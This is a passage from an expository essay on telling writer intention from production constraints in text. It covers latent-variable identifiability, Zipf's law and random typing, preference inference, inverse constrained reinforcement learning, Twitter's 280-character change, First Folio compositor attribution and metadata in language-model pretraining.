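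Soares and colleagues instead assume that a weak association limits how strong the underlying effect can be, and they estimate the limit from past experiments on similar problems. For the postcards, these could be trials in which people wrote on cards of randomly assigned sizes. If the trials showed that writers often compensate, the historian would allow for strong effects even where correlations are weak. Without relevant trials, the method depends on prior judgement. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) uses only experiments, which can reveal a causal structure even if effects cancel. For instance, dictating the same message to people with cards of different sizes would show the direct effect of tight space.

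### A hidden cause without a name

In the printed lines, ampersands are more common when the line is full. Suppose that long words make a line more likely to be full, and that compositors prefer ampersands between surnames. Suppose also that long words are no more common in lines with ampersands, and pairs of surnames no more common in full lines. If the corpus satisfied faithfulness perfectly, this pattern could reveal that a hidden cause exists.

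If full lines led to ampersands, long words would be associated with ampersands, and if ampersands affected whether lines were full, pairs of surnames would be associated with full lines. Neither association is found. So, assuming faithfulness, neither feature affects the other, and if there is no filter, a hidden cause must affect both. But the frequencies and independences would be the same whether that cause was the width of the column or the writer's taste for a compact page.

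## Restricted models, better fit and simplicity as ways to choose

A hidden cause that can take any number of values can produce any string distribution, so a reader needs some further basis for choosing between intention and constraint from text alone. The reader could limit the number of values, look for finer statistics that only one model reproduces, or prefer the explanation that is simpler or presents the writer as more rational.

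### A hidden cause with few values

Two features are not enough to determine the model's probabilities, even if the hidden cause has only two values. The first worked example and the fair-coin model, for instance, produce the same ampersand table from different probabilities. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show that a third feature is usually enough to determine them.

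As before, let W be 1 if a line has some abbreviation other than the ampersand. Assume that there are exactly two kinds of column and that the three features are independent within each kind. Suppose a corpus has these shares:

| Features present | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| full line | 50% |
| ampersand | 50% |
| other abbreviation | 50% |
| full line and ampersand | 40% |
| full line and other abbreviation | 33% |
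| ampersand and other abbreviation | 32.5% |
| all three | 27.75% |

If the features were independent across the whole corpus, each pair would occur together in 25% of lines. The excesses over 25% are 0.15, 0.08 and 0.075. Let π be the share of lines from narrow columns, and let a feature's gap be the difference between its probabilities in narrow and wide columns. Each excess equals π(1 − π) times the gaps of the two features. If we multiply the two excesses that involve fullness and divide by the third, the other gaps cancel:

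π(1 − π) × (gap for fullness)² = 0.15 × 0.08 / 0.075 = 0.16

The share of lines with all three features determines π. With these pairs, a share of 27.75% is possible only if π = 0.5. The gap for fullness is therefore √(0.16 / 0.25) = 0.8. Since half of all lines are full, the probability of a full line is 0.9 in one kind of column and 0.1 in the other. The same calculation gives 0.875 and 0.125 for ampersands, and 0.7 and 0.3 for other abbreviations. The fair-coin model no longer fits, because it gives fullness and ampersands the same gap, which would make the last two excesses equal.

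The general result rests on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For each feature, draw up a matrix with one row for each hidden class, listing the probability of each value of the feature in that class. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With r classes, three features determine all the probabilities and the sizes of the classes, apart from the order in which we list the classes, if

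I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For fullness, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The other two features also have rank 2, so the three ranks sum to 6, exactly what two classes require. If other abbreviations were equally common in both kinds of column, their two rows would be the same and the rank would fall to 1, leaving only two useful features, which Kruskal knew are never enough.

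A yes-or-no feature has a rank of at most 2, so the ranks of three such features add up to at most 6, short of the 8 that three classes require. Allman and colleagues reach the required total by grouping features. Five yes-or-no features can form two pairs and a single, and each pair has four possible values. With four classes, the ranks are then typically 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 features are enough for r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Twenty features are therefore enough for up to 512 classes, far fewer than the number needed to produce every possible distribution over the features.

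Counting unknowns can't reliably replace the theorem. A model with three classes and four yes-or-no features has 14 unknown numbers, fewer than the 15 independent frequencies in the corpus, yet infinitely many sets of values for those unknowns fit equally well.

The guarantee is generic, meaning it can fail only for a set of probabilities with zero volume. Faithfulness is defended in the same way, and both defences are weak because the exceptions may arise for a reason rather than by chance. In the earlier model with both causes, a compact taste and a narrow column had identical effects. Three of the four combinations of taste and column therefore have identical rows, and adding features won't help if taste and column affect those alike too. A reader could work out that half the lines are of the crowded kind, but not how many are crowded because of the writer and how many because of the column.

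When the conditions hold, the reader can sort the lines of the corpus by their probable class. A line with all three features has a 99.3% probability of belonging to the class with more full lines. Allman and colleagues also cover hidden Markov models, in which the hidden class changes from one position to the next with fixed probabilities. Suppose two compositors take turns on a book, and a historian records only whether each line has an ampersand. For almost all parameter values, the frequencies of the eight possible patterns in three consecutive lines determine how often each compositor uses ampersands and how often they swap, because neighbouring lines serve as extra features.

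But the calculation doesn't determine what the classes are. They could be two kinds of writer instead of two kinds of column. Similarly, the historian's two compositors could be one compositor who keeps switching between two cases of type, one of which is short of ampersands.

The assumptions are also questionable. Allman and colleagues take the number of classes as known, and features of a single string are often dependent even within a class. With three features, the two-class model has seven unknowns to match seven frequencies, so it seldom clearly fails to fit. With four, it has nine unknowns to match 15 frequencies, and a corpus could easily refute it. That result would count equally against explaining the classes as two tastes and explaining them as two column widths.

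### Concepts behind the next word

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and it has far more than three features to work with. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether this training is enough to recover the hidden concepts behind a text. They assume that text arises as follows:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) × p(y | c) × p(c)

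Here x is the context, y is the next token, and c is a combination of concept values, such as topic and tone. The concepts can affect each other in any way, but each has a limited set of values. The formula also implies that the next token does not depend on the context once the concepts are known.

Liu and colleagues assume that the network predicts perfectly, and they add four conditions:

- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts. The probability that the most likely combination is wrong, ε, is close to zero.
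- The network stores a vector for each token it can predict, and the differences between these vectors point in enough directions to span the whole space.
- For the tokens used in the proof, learning which of them occurred barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.
- With the context fixed, replacing one of these tokens with another doesn't change the probability of any relevant combination by a large factor.

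The network turns the context into a vector f(x) before it predicts. Under these conditions,

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x)] + b

where the brackets contain the log-probability of every combination of concepts, and the matrix A and vector b are the same for all contexts. The network's internal state is thus, approximately, a linear function of what the context reveals about the hidden concepts. If ε is exactly zero, so is the error. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with this in simulations and in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of models.

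This helps explain why a simple linear classifier can often read a concept, such as whether the output will be in French, from a network's internal state. But because A and b are unknown, researchers who want to find a particular concept usually need labelled examples. To train a classifier for narrow columns, they would need texts with known column widths.

Even then, the classifier might really be detecting taste, because renaming the hidden cause changes neither the log-probabilities nor the network.

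Combining both causes in one model doesn't help, because it violates the first condition. Suppose each book has one writer and one column width, in the proportions used earlier, and that taste and width have the same effects. After reading a very long crowded book, a perfect predictor would give a 60% probability to a narrow column alone, 25% to a compact taste alone and 15% to both. The most likely combination is therefore wrong 40% of the time, however long the book is. The theorem requires an ε close to zero, so it excludes cases in which the text doesn't determine the cause. Liu and colleagues mention that a speaker's intent may never show in the surface of a text.

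### Zipf's law and random typing

We could compare specific models of intention and process on finer statistics instead of restricting the hidden cause. Linguists have spent decades doing this for Zipf's law. Under this law, the frequency of the r-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as common as the first. George Zipf attributed such patterns to people trying to communicate with as little effort as possible.

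In 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing also produces a law of this kind. If a typist hits 26 letter keys at random and, after each letter, hits the space bar with probability 0.18, any particular one-letter word has a probability of 0.18/26, or about 0.007. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the probability of each one by 26/0.82, or about 31.7. So as ranks grow 26-fold, frequencies fall 31.7-fold, which gives α = log 31.7 / log 26 ≈ 1.06. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) derives the general formula, in which the exponent depends only on the size of the alphabet and the probability of a space. Miller concluded that the law can be explained without invoking least effort.

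A formula can roughly describe both random typing and English without the two matching each other. *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts* (2015) fitted three exact versions of the law to 31,075 books, and the best was statistically compatible with just over 40% of them. In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) instead compared ten English works, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*, directly with random texts of the same length.

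Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg tried three versions of random typing. In the first, every character including the space was equally likely. In the second, the letters were equally likely but the space could have a different probability. In the third, each character could have its own probability, such as its frequency in the real book. For each work, they compared the number of different words, the average rank and the spread of the ranks. No version matched any work on any measure. The closest match, for *A Christmas Carol*, was 36.8 standard deviations away. In most settings, the random texts had too many different words. The researchers point out that random typing keeps producing new words, while writers mostly draw on a vocabulary they already have.

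This is strong evidence against those versions of random typing, though Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg concede that parameter values they didn't try might fit. It is much weaker evidence for least effort. A defender of random typing can also change the model. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) acknowledges that a modified version might have realistic word lengths and still obey Zipf's law. *Explaining Zipf's Law via Mental Lexicon* (2013) derives the law from a different random process, which adds whole words to the text with random probabilities instead of typing them letter by letter. Evidence against one process model doesn't rule out the others, including the uninformative one that forces each text on the writer with the right probability.

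#### Word length and predictability

A related dispute concerns word length. Common words tend to be short, but random typing also produces this pattern, since every extra letter makes a word rarer. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2018), in *Information content versus word length in natural language*, defend the more specific claim that a word's average surprisal predicts its length better than its frequency does, as they had found in 10 of the 11 languages they studied. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context, so "States" has a low surprisal after "United". They interpret the result as a sign of efficient communication, with longer words carrying more information.

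Random typing can't produce that result, because earlier words don't affect later ones. A word's surprisal then depends only on its frequency, so neither can predict length better than the other. In principle, this is the right kind of test, because the rival model can't produce the pattern under any settings. But the pattern may not be universal. According to Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *The optimality of word lengths*, later studies found that it was weaker than the link between frequency and length, and that some languages lack it.

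Piantadosi and colleagues also object that the random typing model is false regardless of what it predicts, because speakers know whole words and choose them for their meanings. This is a good objection, but it relies on what psychologists know about speakers, not on the statistics of text.

#### An optimal code without a purpose

*Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin, 2020) proves that random typing is itself an optimal code, meaning that no other way of assigning a different string to each word would make the average word shorter. The debate had assumed that random typing and saving effort are opposites.

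The proof has two steps. First, an optimal code gives the shortest strings to the most common words and leaves no short string unused. If a common word had a longer string than a rare one, swapping the two strings would reduce the average length by the difference between the words' probabilities times the difference between the strings' lengths. Second, random typing produces such a code, because all strings of the same length are equally likely, longer strings are always less likely, and every possible string eventually occurs.

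For example, suppose the keyboard has only the letters a and b, and the typist hits the space bar with probability 0.2 after each letter. The words "a" and "b" each have a probability of 0.1, and the four two-letter words each have a probability of 0.04. The average word has five letters. If "a" and "bb" swapped probabilities, the average length would rise by (0.1 − 0.04) × (2 − 1) = 0.06.

Real languages are less efficient than the random typist's text. Petrini and colleagues measure efficiency on a scale where 0% means that word lengths are unrelated to frequencies, and 100% means that the most common words have the shortest of the lengths in use. Written languages average 62% or 67%, depending on the collection of texts. If we cut off the random typist's words at any maximum length, they score 100%. Taking efficiency as a sign of purpose would therefore mean attributing more purpose to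 the typist than to any human language.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues argue instead that if random typing is optimal, finding a law in random text doesn't show that optimization can't explain the law in language. They are right, and this undermines Miller's argument. They also acknowledge that the typist is optimal only by this one standard, which may not satisfy all the demands on a natural language. But their proof equally undermines the reverse inference, that finding the law in a text shows its writer was trying to save effort. If the letter "a" suddenly took much more effort to type, people trying to save effort would use it less, while a typist who saves effort by accident would carry on as before. We can't tell from a text written before that change which of them wrote it.

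Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, finds that long-running disputes over laws like Zipf's come mostly from differences in methods, models and interpretations, not from new findings.

### The simplest or most rational explanation

If several models fit equally well, many scientists would choose the simplest. For the ampersand table, we could count the numbers that each model needs. A direct effect of fullness on ampersands needs three: the share of full lines, the probability of an ampersand in a full line, and the probability of one in a short line. A hidden cause with two values needs five. The count would favour a direct effect for every table of two features, even if narrow columns had produced the table. It also can't separate narrow columns from compact tastes, since both models need five numbers.

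*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a more sophisticated measure of simplicity also fails. It divides the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes, and turns the reward function into a policy π, the person's actual behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

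For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than a corpus can show.

Three of the pairs that always fit are degenerate. Applied to a sender who clips telegrams, they are:

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person plans | The sender |
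|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | nothing | produces the same behaviour whatever the goal | has no preferences and clips mechanically |
| (p_g, R_π) | a score of 1 for whatever they actually do, and 0 for anything else | chooses the action with the highest score | wants exactly these words, for their own sake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | a score of −1 for whatever they actually do, and 0 for anything else | chooses the action with the lowest score | hates these words and always does what they hate most |

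The first two resemble the process-constraint and author-intention versions of the model in which the text is a copy of a hidden variable.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the true pair has 10,000 bits. One short routine can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, and another can turn the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. If the routines take 100 bits in total, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,100 bits. The same reasoning applies to whichever pair is simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always within 100 bits of the minimum.

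By itself, this doesn't make them likely. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a lead of 100 bits would be overwhelming. The argument also needs the true pair to be much more complex than the behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to believe but call a conjecture. A realistic account of someone's goals and mistakes has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, also disagree about which behaviour is rational. The behaviour doesn't settle these disagreements, so a verdict on them adds information.

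Reversing both parts of the true pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A sender who wants to save money and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one who wants to waste money and plans just as badly as the first plans well. The reversal adds only a few bits to the description. If it adds ten, the prior favours the sensible sender by about 1,000 to 1, and observing more behaviour won't change those odds.

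The main objection to the argument is that those ten bits depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the difference in complexity is bounded by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the routines the argument relies on are short. Ordinary programming languages easily qualify, since a simple loop can find the highest-scoring action. However, there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

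The objection doesn't make simplicity a reliable way to infer intentions from text. Someone who picks a language because it gives sensible human goals short descriptions has already decided which goals are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The theorem implies that people can't have learned all of these assumptions from watching behaviour.

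If we prefer the explanation that makes the sender more rational, we would have to explain a misspelled address in a telegram by a wish to misspell it. A sender who wants exactly those words for their own sake is perfectly rational, since no other behaviour would satisfy that wish better. A common compromise is to assume that people are mostly rational but make random errors. This accounts for occasional slips, but people also repeat the same mistakes, and under this assumption a repeated mistake counts as a preference.

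### Forbidden or merely disliked

Engineers face a similar choice when they want a robot or a driving program to learn limits from human demonstrations. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers which actions are off limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two routes, worth 10 and 9 points, where the expert always takes the one worth 9. The 10-point route may pass through a forbidden place, or the expert may dislike somewhere along it enough to give up more than one point to avoid it.

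The same numbers work for a typist who writes menus. Suppose "café" is worth 10 points to the typist and "cafe" is worth 9, but every menu has "cafe". The typewriter may have no é, which is a production constraint, or the typist may find accents fussy and count each as a loss of 2 points. The menus would be the same. Now suppose the typist moves to a French restaurant, where leaving out the accent looks careless and "cafe" is worth only 7:

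| Explanation | Old job | French restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| no é on the typewriter | "cafe" is the only option | "cafe" is still the only option |
| dislike of accents | "café" is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the typist writes "cafe" (9) | "café" is still worth 8, so the typist now writes "café" instead of "cafe" (7) |

The difference matters to engineers because a program that learned a penalty where there was really a hard limit would break the limit whenever the reward outweighed the penalty. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a rule such as not hitting pedestrians is more naturally a hard limit than a penalty.

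The method in that paper looks for the bans that make the demonstrations most likely, assuming that the expert chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. Without a ban or a dislike, the typist would write "café" 73% of the time, so ten menus in a row with "cafe" would have a probability of about two in a million. With a missing key, the ten menus are certain. With the 2-point dislike, their probability is 4.4%, so the missing key fits the menus better. But a 12-point dislike would make them almost certain too. No number of menus with "cafe" could therefore refute a strong enough dislike, although a single typed "café" would refute the missing key.

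Many different sets of bans also fit the same demonstrations. The program could forbid everything the expert never did, so researchers usually look for the fewest bans that explain the behaviour. This makes sense if unnecessary bans do harm, but it can miss real ones. If the typewriter also had no ñ, and no dish on the menu needed one, the method would never list the missing ñ. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), which learns how a quadcopter should avoid collisions, adds more preferences of this kind to choose among the possible bans.

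Most of these methods avoid the hardest part of the problem by assuming that the rewards are known. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, takes the main task's reward as given and learns only what the expert must not do. For a car, the reward might be a short journey. A reader of the menus doesn't know the typist's reward. If the typist simply thought that "cafe" looked better, that preference would explain the menus without a missing key or a dislike of accents.

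## Evidence from outside the text

To find out why the menus say "cafe", one could look at the typewriter. If it has an é key, the typist chose to leave out the accents. If the typewriter is gone, there may be other evidence, such as a change of machines partway through the menus, a repair bill that lists the keys, or menus from other restaurants. Such evidence can settle the question when the menus can't, but it always needs an assumption about how it relates to them. For example, someone might have added the é key after the typist left.

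### When the limit changes

On 7 November 2017, Twitter raised the tweet limit from 140 characters to 280. This is close to resetting the whole ampersand corpus in wide columns. If the old limit had caused the ampersands, they should have become rarer after the change.

*How Constraints Affect Content* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2018) compares tweets of 136 to 140 characters from shortly before and shortly after Twitter raised its 140-character limit. People had often cut tweets of this length to fit the old limit, but they had plenty of room under the new one. The study used equal numbers of tweets from each user before and after the change, which gave about 12,000 pairs. As a control, it compared 9,000 pairs of tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which fit easily under either limit.

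| Average number per tweet | 136–140 characters, before | 136–140 characters, after | 91–100 characters, before | 91–100 characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "&" | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| "and" | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| abbreviations | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| contracted verbs and negations | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

In the longer tweets, the combined frequency of "&" and "and" hardly changed, but the ampersand's share fell from 30% to 21%. In the shorter tweets, its share stayed at about 9%. A change of taste across Twitter would probably have affected the shorter tweets too, so this favours the production constraint. When tweets were matched by hashtag instead of by user, the ampersand's share fell from 42% to 30%.

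Gligorić and colleagues count contractions such as "I'm" among the effects of the character limit, but contractions fell just as much in the control tweets, so something else probably explains most of the fall.

The comparison also has a weakness, because it matches tweets by length and the limit affects length. Before the change, someone with a 160-character message had to cut it, which put it in the group of longer tweets. Afterwards they could post it in full, and it dropped out of the comparison. Ampersands could therefore have become rarer in the group because these messages left it, even if nobody had used "&" to save space. This would require longer messages to contain more ampersands regardless of the limit, which may well be the case, since even after the change the ampersand's share was 21% in the longer tweets and 9% in the shorter ones.

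Habit could also explain that difference. Suppose that without the old limit, the longer tweets would have had the same 9% share as the shorter ones. The limit would then have raised the share by 21 percentage points, of which only 9 disappeared in the first weeks. Anyone who assumed that people adjust at once would attribute the other 12 points to taste, although the limit had caused them too. Gligorić and colleagues similarly note that the measured effects would have been larger without the users who kept to 140 characters out of nostalgia.

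#### Where the tweets pile up

The lengths of tweets are clearer evidence than their wording. *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2020) uses a 1% sample of tweets from January 2017 to October 2019. Before the limit rose from 140 to 280 characters, 9% of English tweets had exactly 140. Across the 20 languages studied that got the new limit, the share of tweets with 136 to 140 characters dropped immediately and fell from 7.0% to 1.2% over the whole period. The share with 276 to 280 characters rose for about six months and ended at 1.5%.

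If people had liked 140-character tweets, or had written them because others did, the peak at 140 would probably have faded slowly, and there would have been no reason for a new one at exactly 280. A constraint explains both changes. It also explains why the new peak is smaller, since fewer messages would run past 280 characters than past 140.

Twitter didn't raise the limit for Japanese, Korean and Chinese, in which 140 characters can hold more information. To account for other changes on the platform, Gligorić and colleagues compared the growth in average tweet length between languages with and without the new limit, a method called difference in differences. They found that the new limit made tweets 6.2% longer. The method assumes that without the new limit, average length would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

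Automated accounts and third-party apps were the slowest to adapt. In English, Arabic and Indonesian, their tweets still had a peak at 140 characters after the limit rose to 280, perhaps because nobody had updated the software. A reader who had only these tweets from 2019 and knew the current limit might conclude that their writers preferred 140 characters.

The limit also affected what people wanted to write. Twitter's engineers had found that tweet lengths mostly follow a smooth curve, with an excess just below the limit. They took the excess to be messages that people had squeezed to fit. Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, repeated the calculation:

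| | Web | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| squeezed to fit 140 characters, before the change (estimate) | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| longer than 140 characters, after the change | 24.8% | 10.9% |
| squeezed to fit 280 characters, after the change (estimate) | 6.9% | 2.6% |

Twitter's forecast assumed that people would keep trying to write messages of the same length. This was roughly right at first, but over about six months web users came to write more long tweets than it predicted. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the limit's total effect, including its effect on how much people set out to say, and can't isolate the effect on someone who wants to send the same message under both limits.

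### Who set the type

Historians can't change the limits that printers worked under, but they can look for a record of how a book was made. Several compositors set the type for Shakespeare's First Folio (1623), and their spellings differed, so some pages have "doe" and "deere" where others have "do" and "deare". In 1963 the bibliographer Charlton Hinman divided the pages among five compositors according to the spelling of "do", "go" and "here". He assumed that each compositor kept to the same spellings because doing so made the work easier.

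Ryskina, Alpert-Abrams and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Compositor Attribution in the First Folio of Shakespeare*, turned this method into a statistical model. They lined up the Folio with a modernised edition, which identifies each word and leaves only its spelling to explain. For a page set by compositor c, with modern words m, Folio spellings d and spaces s after commas, the model is

P(c, d, s | m) = P(c) × ∏ P(dⱼ | mⱼ, c) × ∏ P(sₖ | c)

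where ∏ means multiplying over all the words or all the commas on the page. The spelling probabilities depend on general habits, such as ending words in "-ie" instead of "-y", and in some versions on habits for particular words.

Suppose compositor A spells "do" as "doe" 80% of the time, compositor B does so 20% of the time, and they set equally many pages. If a page has "doe" four times and "do" once, the odds are (0.8/0.2)⁴ × (0.2/0.8) = 64 to 1 that A set it. The program starts with random guesses about these habits, then alternates between assigning pages to compositors and re-estimating each compositor's habits.

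The best version agreed with the bibliographers' attributions on about 87% of pages, even when software had transcribed the pages with many errors. A simpler version that used only Hinman's three words agreed with his attribution on 68% of pages, while random assignment would agree on about 23%. But the bibliographers could be wrong, and they relied on much the same evidence, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Some scholars reject part or all of the method.

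The modernised text shows which word Shakespeare chose but not how the manuscript spelled it, so the model also assumes that the manuscript's spelling did not affect the printed spelling, or at least did not vary from page to page in a way that looks like a change of compositor. If one play was set from Shakespeare's own manuscript and another from a scribe's copy, and the compositors followed the spelling of both faithfully, the model could wrongly attribute the differences between the manuscripts to a change of compositor.

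The same question is central to a dispute over *2 Henry VI*. Paul Vincent argued that playwrights usually preferred either "O" or "Oh" and that the Folio's compositors regularly followed their copy, so a change in the spelling could indicate a change of author. The *New Oxford Shakespeare Authorship Companion* cites this argument to support the view that Christopher Marlowe co-wrote the play. Brian Vickers re-examined the spellings in the order the two compositors worked. A change from "O" to "Oh" is weaker evidence of a change of author if the compositors freely changed spellings.

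Lack of space could also affect the spelling. The bibliographer Philip Gaskell, whom Shute quotes, suggested that a compositor who usually spelled "doe" might drop the "e" to make a line fit. "Do" is one of Hinman's three words, so a tight line could make one compositor look like another. Shute's finding that Caxton's compositor didn't change spellings to fill lines is some evidence against this, but it concerns only one compositor, 140 years before the Folio.

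The spaces after commas are weaker evidence of personal habit. In prose, compositors adjusted the spaces between words to fill the line, whereas in verse they could put the extra space at the end. The Folio contains both, and the model doesn't distinguish them, so it could mistake a change from verse to prose for a change of compositor. Adding the spaces to a version based on general spelling habits raised its agreement with Hinman's attribution from 75% to 88%. Some of that gain may come from real habits, but compositors could be harder to tell apart on pages of the same kind of text than the 88% suggests.

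### Source labels in training text

People who collect web pages usually keep each page's address, which is a partial record of the text's origin, but language models normally train on the text alone. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

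The labels worked equally well when the researchers replaced each site's name with a random string. They therefore helped the model by identifying which documents came from the same site, not by describing the site. Such a label could show that day-first dates cluster on certain sites, but not whether the writers chose that order or the sites' software imposed it.

How finely the labels divide the documents also matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full addresses sped up training, while quality scores and broad topic labels did not. Gao and colleagues had success with topic labels, but these were as specific as "technology leader biography". *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels in general speed up training and coarse ones don't.

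*MAPLE* (2026) kept the origin of news articles during training and found a modest but consistent benefit. It suggests that labels can help wherever several answers are valid and the label shows which one applies. For example, a web address ending in .uk makes "4/5" more likely to mean 4 May than April 5.

Labels can also make a model perform worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated artificial text from 32 combinations of grammar rules and labelled half of the training examples with the rules that had produced them. The labels improved next-symbol prediction only if the model also received them at test time. Without them, it was worse than a model trained without labels at working out the rules from a short prompt. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels continued the text grammatically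 81% of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, both succeeded about 82% of the time.

A label can separate convention from constraint only if it describes how the text was produced. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) shows that much of this information is lost. The web corpus C4 kept only lines ending in punctuation such as a full stop, which removed nearly all headings. The book corpus Books3 went through a converter whose default settings marked headings with "#". A novel's dashes can also depend on the copy. One transcription of *Moby-Dick* has 1,730 long dashes and no double hyphens, while another has 1,714 double hyphens and no long dashes.

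A learner with only these files might attribute all these patterns to the writers. Freeburg found no documentation of how much of this markup the major public corpora contain, and argues that whoever first processes a document has to record which structure came from the writer and which from the software. Later methods can't fully make up for the omission. For instance, *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind its answers, but a dataset's name doesn't show which of its features came from a converter.

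### Comparing sources

Comparing several sources can help distinguish the two models, even without a record of how each text was produced. If the same mechanism operates in every source, it should produce the same relationship in each, even when the sources differ in other ways.

Comparing texts from two printing houses can distinguish a direct effect from a hidden cause when a single corpus can't. Suppose 30% of one house's lines are in narrow columns, compared with 70% of the other's. If a full line leads directly to an ampersand, 80% of full lines will have one at both houses. Suppose instead that column width is a hidden cause of both features, each of which has a probability of 0.887 in narrow columns and 0.113 in wide ones. The share will then be 71% at the first house and 85% at the second, because more of the first house's full lines come from wide columns.

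This assumes that the houses' compositors respond to full lines the same way. If they had different habits, a direct effect could also produce 71% and 85%. And even if there is a hidden cause, it could be the writers' taste instead of column width.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of such comparisons for hospital records. Only the structure of the argument carries over to text, because the paper's setting is clinical and its work is purely theoretical, with no patient data.

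They ask whether a disease affects survival in the same way at every hospital, when researchers see only an imperfect summary of each patient's condition. Patients with the same summary will have the same death rate everywhere if three things are true:

- The same true condition carries the same risk at every hospital.
- Neither the summary nor the decision to order a test affects survival directly.
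- Patients with the same summary have the same mix of true conditions at every hospital.

If the death rates differ, at least one of the three is false, but the comparison doesn't show which. In their example, a computer flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at hospital A and 77.3% at hospital B, a gap of 9.6 percentage points before rounding. Two models explain this equally well:

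| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| patients with sepsis, A and B | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| errors in the flag | 10% | none |
| deaths among patients with sepsis, A and B | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| deaths among patients without sepsis, A and B | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
| deaths among flagged patients, A and B | 67.6%, 77.3% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| effect of moving a patient with sepsis from A to B | none | risk of death rises by 9.6 points |

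In the different-patients model, 79% of the flagged patients at A really have sepsis, compared with 95% at B, because sepsis is more common at B. In the different-care model, the flag is always right and B's patients do worse. Both models also give the same death rates for unflagged patients. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but adding more patients would not explain it.

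Equal death rates wouldn't prove that the disease carries the same risk everywhere either. Suppose half the flagged patients have an unrecorded trait that raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points at A and lowers it by 10 at B, while the other half have the opposite pattern. The overall rates would match even though every patient's risk differed between A and B. Shahin and colleagues point out that this requires exact cancellation, so equal rates give some support to the three conditions taken together. That support is weaker where people deliberately offset differences, as the postcard writers did.

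#### Measurements that break the tie

Extra measurements can settle the question. The simplest way is to give every patient a test that works identically at both hospitals and captures everything about their condition that matters for survival. Researchers could then compare patients with the same result. In the example, a perfect sepsis test would show whether 30% or 34% of A's patients had sepsis, and whether patients with sepsis were equally likely to die at both hospitals.

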